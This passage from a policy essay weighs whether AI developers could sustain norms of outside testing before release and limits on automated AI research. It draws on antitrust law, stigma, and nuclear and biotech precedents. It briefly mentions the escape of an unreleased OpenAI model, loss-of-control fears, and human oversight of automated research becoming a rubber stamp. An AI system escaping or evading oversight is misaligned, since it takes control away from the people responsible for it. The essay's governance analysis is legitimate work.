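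Company leaders also say they want limits, whereas the flu researchers of 2012 wanted to resume their experiments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to require tests for several dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research. When he proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Critics object that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could stop itself, a point The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) said had merit. The leaders answer that they would hold back if their rivals did. Such conditional support can sustain a norm only if the companies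 can check on one another.

### Conditions against

A company that pulls ahead in AI keeps much of the gain in revenue, investment and talent, whereas the benefits of solar geoengineering would go mostly to the world at large. AI developers are therefore more strongly tempted to proceed than people were in most cases where they gave up a valuable technology.

Unlike poison gas, AI is a consumer product. More than a billion people use it, and many who worry about it still want the next version. Huamani describes a lawsuit brought by paying subscribers, who argued that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

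AI also improves in small steps, mostly inside companies, so no single step stands out as the first gas attack or the first edited baby did. Some developers reject the restraint altogether. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling Chinese officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often follow a rival norm, under which a developer needs a good reason to withhold a model. Vermeer quotes a 2023 statement published by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which urged people to "embrace openness, transparency, and broad access" to reduce harm from AI.

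### Two candidate norms

One possible norm is that no company releases a frontier model until outside evaluators have tested it. Another is that no company lets AI carry out AI research beyond an agreed limit without human oversight. The table compares both norms with the conditions.

| | Outside testing before release | Limit on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| The breach | Releasing a frontier model before independent evaluators have finished | Letting AI agents do research beyond the limit with nobody reviewing it |
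| Who would see it | Customers, rivals and the evaluators | Some staff, and any evaluators working inside the company |
| Who would punish it | Business customers, cloud platforms, staff and the press | Staff who resign or speak out, and few others |
| Number of developers | Few at the frontier, many just behind it | Few |
| Scarce researchers | Have some bargaining power | Lose it as AI does more of the research |
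| Chip and cloud suppliers | Clouds could refuse to host an untested model | Could cut off computing power, but cannot easily tell how a company uses it |
| Leaders' support | Broad in principle | Depends on what rivals do |
| Private gain from a breach | Weeks of extra sales | A lead that could grow with each generation |
| Cost to users of keeping the norm | A short wait | Slower improvement |
| Clarity of the line | Clear for release, vague for what counts as a test | Unclear |
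| Rivals in China | Already face security assessments at home | Would have to open secret work to inspection |
| Open-weight developers | Cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it | Mostly too far behind to matter yet |

The testing norm has much better prospects. Release is public, so a company that skipped the test would have to admit it or lie. The idea would also be familiar to China's government. According to Abiri, China's 2023 rules for generative AI require security assessments, although they also demand adherence to "core socialist values" and Beijing dropped a plan to license every service in advance.

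A company could comply with the norm in name only by choosing a friendly evaluator, allowing just three days for testing, or submitting a different version from the one it sells. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, which Felstead considers a useful first step, but both companies had already released those models. The norm would be harder to evade if it set a minimum testing period and let evaluators publish their findings. Even then, it would not cover dangers that arise before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's unreleased model.

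Critics also suspect that mandatory tests would protect the largest companies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares these companies to drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. A norm that applied only to the most capable models would address much of this objection, since few small developers train them.

The limit on automated research addresses what Amodei and the July signatories fear most, but it is much harder to uphold. AI already does part of the research, so the companies would have to agree on how much automation to allow. "Human oversight" can also become a formality. If one researcher has to approve 500 experiments in an eight-hour day, each gets less than a minute, and the company can still report that a person approved them all.

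The inequality from the beginning shows how much secrecy matters. Suppose breaking either norm is worth 10 to a company and its managers' qualms count for 2. To deter a breach, the chance of exposure times the sanction then has to exceed 8. If outsiders notice 95 percent of untested releases, a sanction of 8.5 is enough. If they notice only 10 percent of breaches of the research limit, the sanction has to be above 80. Evaluators inside the company who caught half of those breaches would lower that threshold to 16. In reality, breaking the research limit would probably be worth more than releasing an untested system, so deterring it would take an even larger sanction.

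A simpler rule, such as a fixed waiting period, might help. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research gives evaluators a date to check, while a limit on "automation" leads to disputes over what counts. A fixed wait controls less, since automated research could run unsupervised once it ended, but people could tell when a company had broken it.

### What comparative studies conclude

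Vermeer's study for RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without consensus about the risks, and noted that many signatories of the 2023 pause letter ignored it themselves. He acknowledged that an incident that made the public aware of catastrophic risk might change this. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly such an incident, but the missing signatures on the Paris Call show that it did not produce a consensus.

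He also found that governments control physical things much better than software or knowledge. The United States once restricted exports of strong encryption, but the algorithms spread anyway. The weakened versions it allowed abroad contributed to security flaws that researchers were still finding in emergency services' radios in 2023.

Vermeer matches three possible futures to these precedents. If dangerous AI needs enormous resources and hardware that inspectors can monitor, nuclear governance is a useful model. If AI poses little risk, the looser governance used for the internet would be enough. If AI is both dangerous and cheap, he suggests something closer to the governance of genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies turned researchers' norms into guidelines. Because costs fall so fast, an AI system could fit the first future when it is new and the third a few years later.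 Norms would then be needed most when there were too many developers for them to work well.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Few recommend simply copying an institution such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Several favour monitoring advanced chips, much as inspectors monitor uranium. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a thief who copies a finished model needs far less hardware to run it than the company needed to train it.

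Two episodes in the review are relevant to norms. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. Katja Grace concluded in a 2015 study that his success was limited or ambiguous. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one interpretation because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could easily make the same objection to Amodei's plan, which is meant to slow AI without giving up the American lead.

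Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that leads do not last, so there is little to win. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. He adds that good regulation often costs little, citing a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

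His evidence supports outside testing more strongly than a slowdown. If rivals are close behind, a company gains little lasting advantage by racing, but it can also lose its lead quickly by slowing down. If a company that is six months ahead halves its speed, a rival at full speed will catch up in a year, unless the rival was relying on the leader's discoveries and slows down too. Outside testing delays a company much less, because research can continue while evaluators examine the finished model. The gap also remained after 2025, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026.

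### Objections to arguing from analogy

Armies could give up poison gas without giving up much else, but AI is useful for almost everything. Critics of the nuclear comparison say this difference alone makes the comparison misleading. Their objection rules out a norm against AI in general, but it is weaker against the two candidate norms, because each forbids one way of developing or releasing AI and does not restrict how AI is used.

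Other objections concern the evidence. Hatz notes that history offers no counterfactuals, there has been only one nuclear age, and AI may change faster than scholars can find the right comparison for it. Vermeer repeats Maas's warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". The conditions used here are also subject to selection bias.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, show what will not work, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. Comparing the conditions a norm depends on is also safer than comparing whole technologies. For any norm, it makes sense to ask whether outsiders would notice a breach, even if AI has little in common with a bomb. The answers to such questions can show where a norm is weak, but not how likely it is to hold.

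### Whom stigma drives away

The stigma against poison gas may have discouraged military officers from building careers around it, and people who favour stigmatizing frontier AI work can cite this as a precedent. If talented researchers avoided frontier companies in the same way, progress would slow and the companies would lose influence.

The opposing argument is that stigma works best on people with scruples, as it does in solar geoengineering. Resignations from AI companies might therefore leave the careless in charge. This seems the greater danger for AI, because money and prestige will keep attracting replacements. But much depends on whom the stigma targets. Disapproval of a company that skips outside testing would give careful researchers a reason to stay and object, unlike the blanket distrust of virologists.

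Stigma can also become part of partisan identity. Fortune (2026) describes an August quarrel in which David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump, said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a hindrance that big companies exploit, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. If people come to associate restraint with one company or party, opponents of that company or party may reject it for that reason alone.

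So far, opinion on restraining AI development does not divide neatly along party lines. Abiri quotes both a Republican and a Democratic senator saying that the United States must beat China in AI. Suspicion of the companies is just as widely shared. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a critique by Hanley and Rao (2026) in a liberal magazine, called the companies' request for relief from antitrust law a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from a Republican administration.

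### Agreements among competitors

A pact among AI developers to slow down is an agreement to compete less, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but they usually condemn a plain agreement to restrict output without that weighing.

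Felstead applies this to four ways of pausing development when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, which Alaga and Schuett had proposed in 2023:

- If each company decides for itself, even under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, because a court may see a restriction on output.
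- If they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause when any model fails, the risk remains, but objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

A norm that each company follows on its own, out of conviction or fear of disapproval, is therefore safer than a contract. The testing norm could work this way. A common limit on automated research would be riskier because the companies would have to agree on it.

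Four subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow down (*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs also cite the July employee statement. They do not object to any company slowing down by itself, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

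The companies' public statements help rivals trust one another, but the plaintiffs in the case can also use them as evidence against the companies. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and Felstead notes that courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of one.

In September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether safety agreements need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which officials say whether they would challenge a particular plan. One noted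 that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding in the name of public safety.

The best argument for some antitrust relief is that fear of a lawsuit can deter even lawful cooperation, as Felstead points out. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Official guidance would probably be enough for shared testing. It would do less to protect an agreed limit on research, because customers could still sue even if officials promised not to.

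### Whether voluntary norms delay legislation

Voluntary promises can give legislators a reason to wait, which is partly why biologists made them in 1974. Abiri sees the same weakness in international statements on AI. The only firm commitment governments made in the Bletchley Declaration, signed at a British summit in 2023, was to meet again. One of the Chamber's experts thought the major developers had already shown they lack the incentives to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance instead of cooperation among companies.

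Norms can also prepare the way for law, as the companies' safety frameworks did in California, New York and the European Union. Outside testing is a good candidate for legislation because evaluators already do some of it and legislators can see what it costs. Automated research is a worse candidate because outsiders cannot observe customs that develop inside the companies and, if Amodei is right about the speed of progress, a voluntary limit may not have time to mature before it is needed. Legislators could begin with access for evaluators and a fixed waiting period, both of which Anthropic is trying, and leave the harder question of how much research to automate until they have better information. With a legal requirement, the companies would also not have to agree among themselves.
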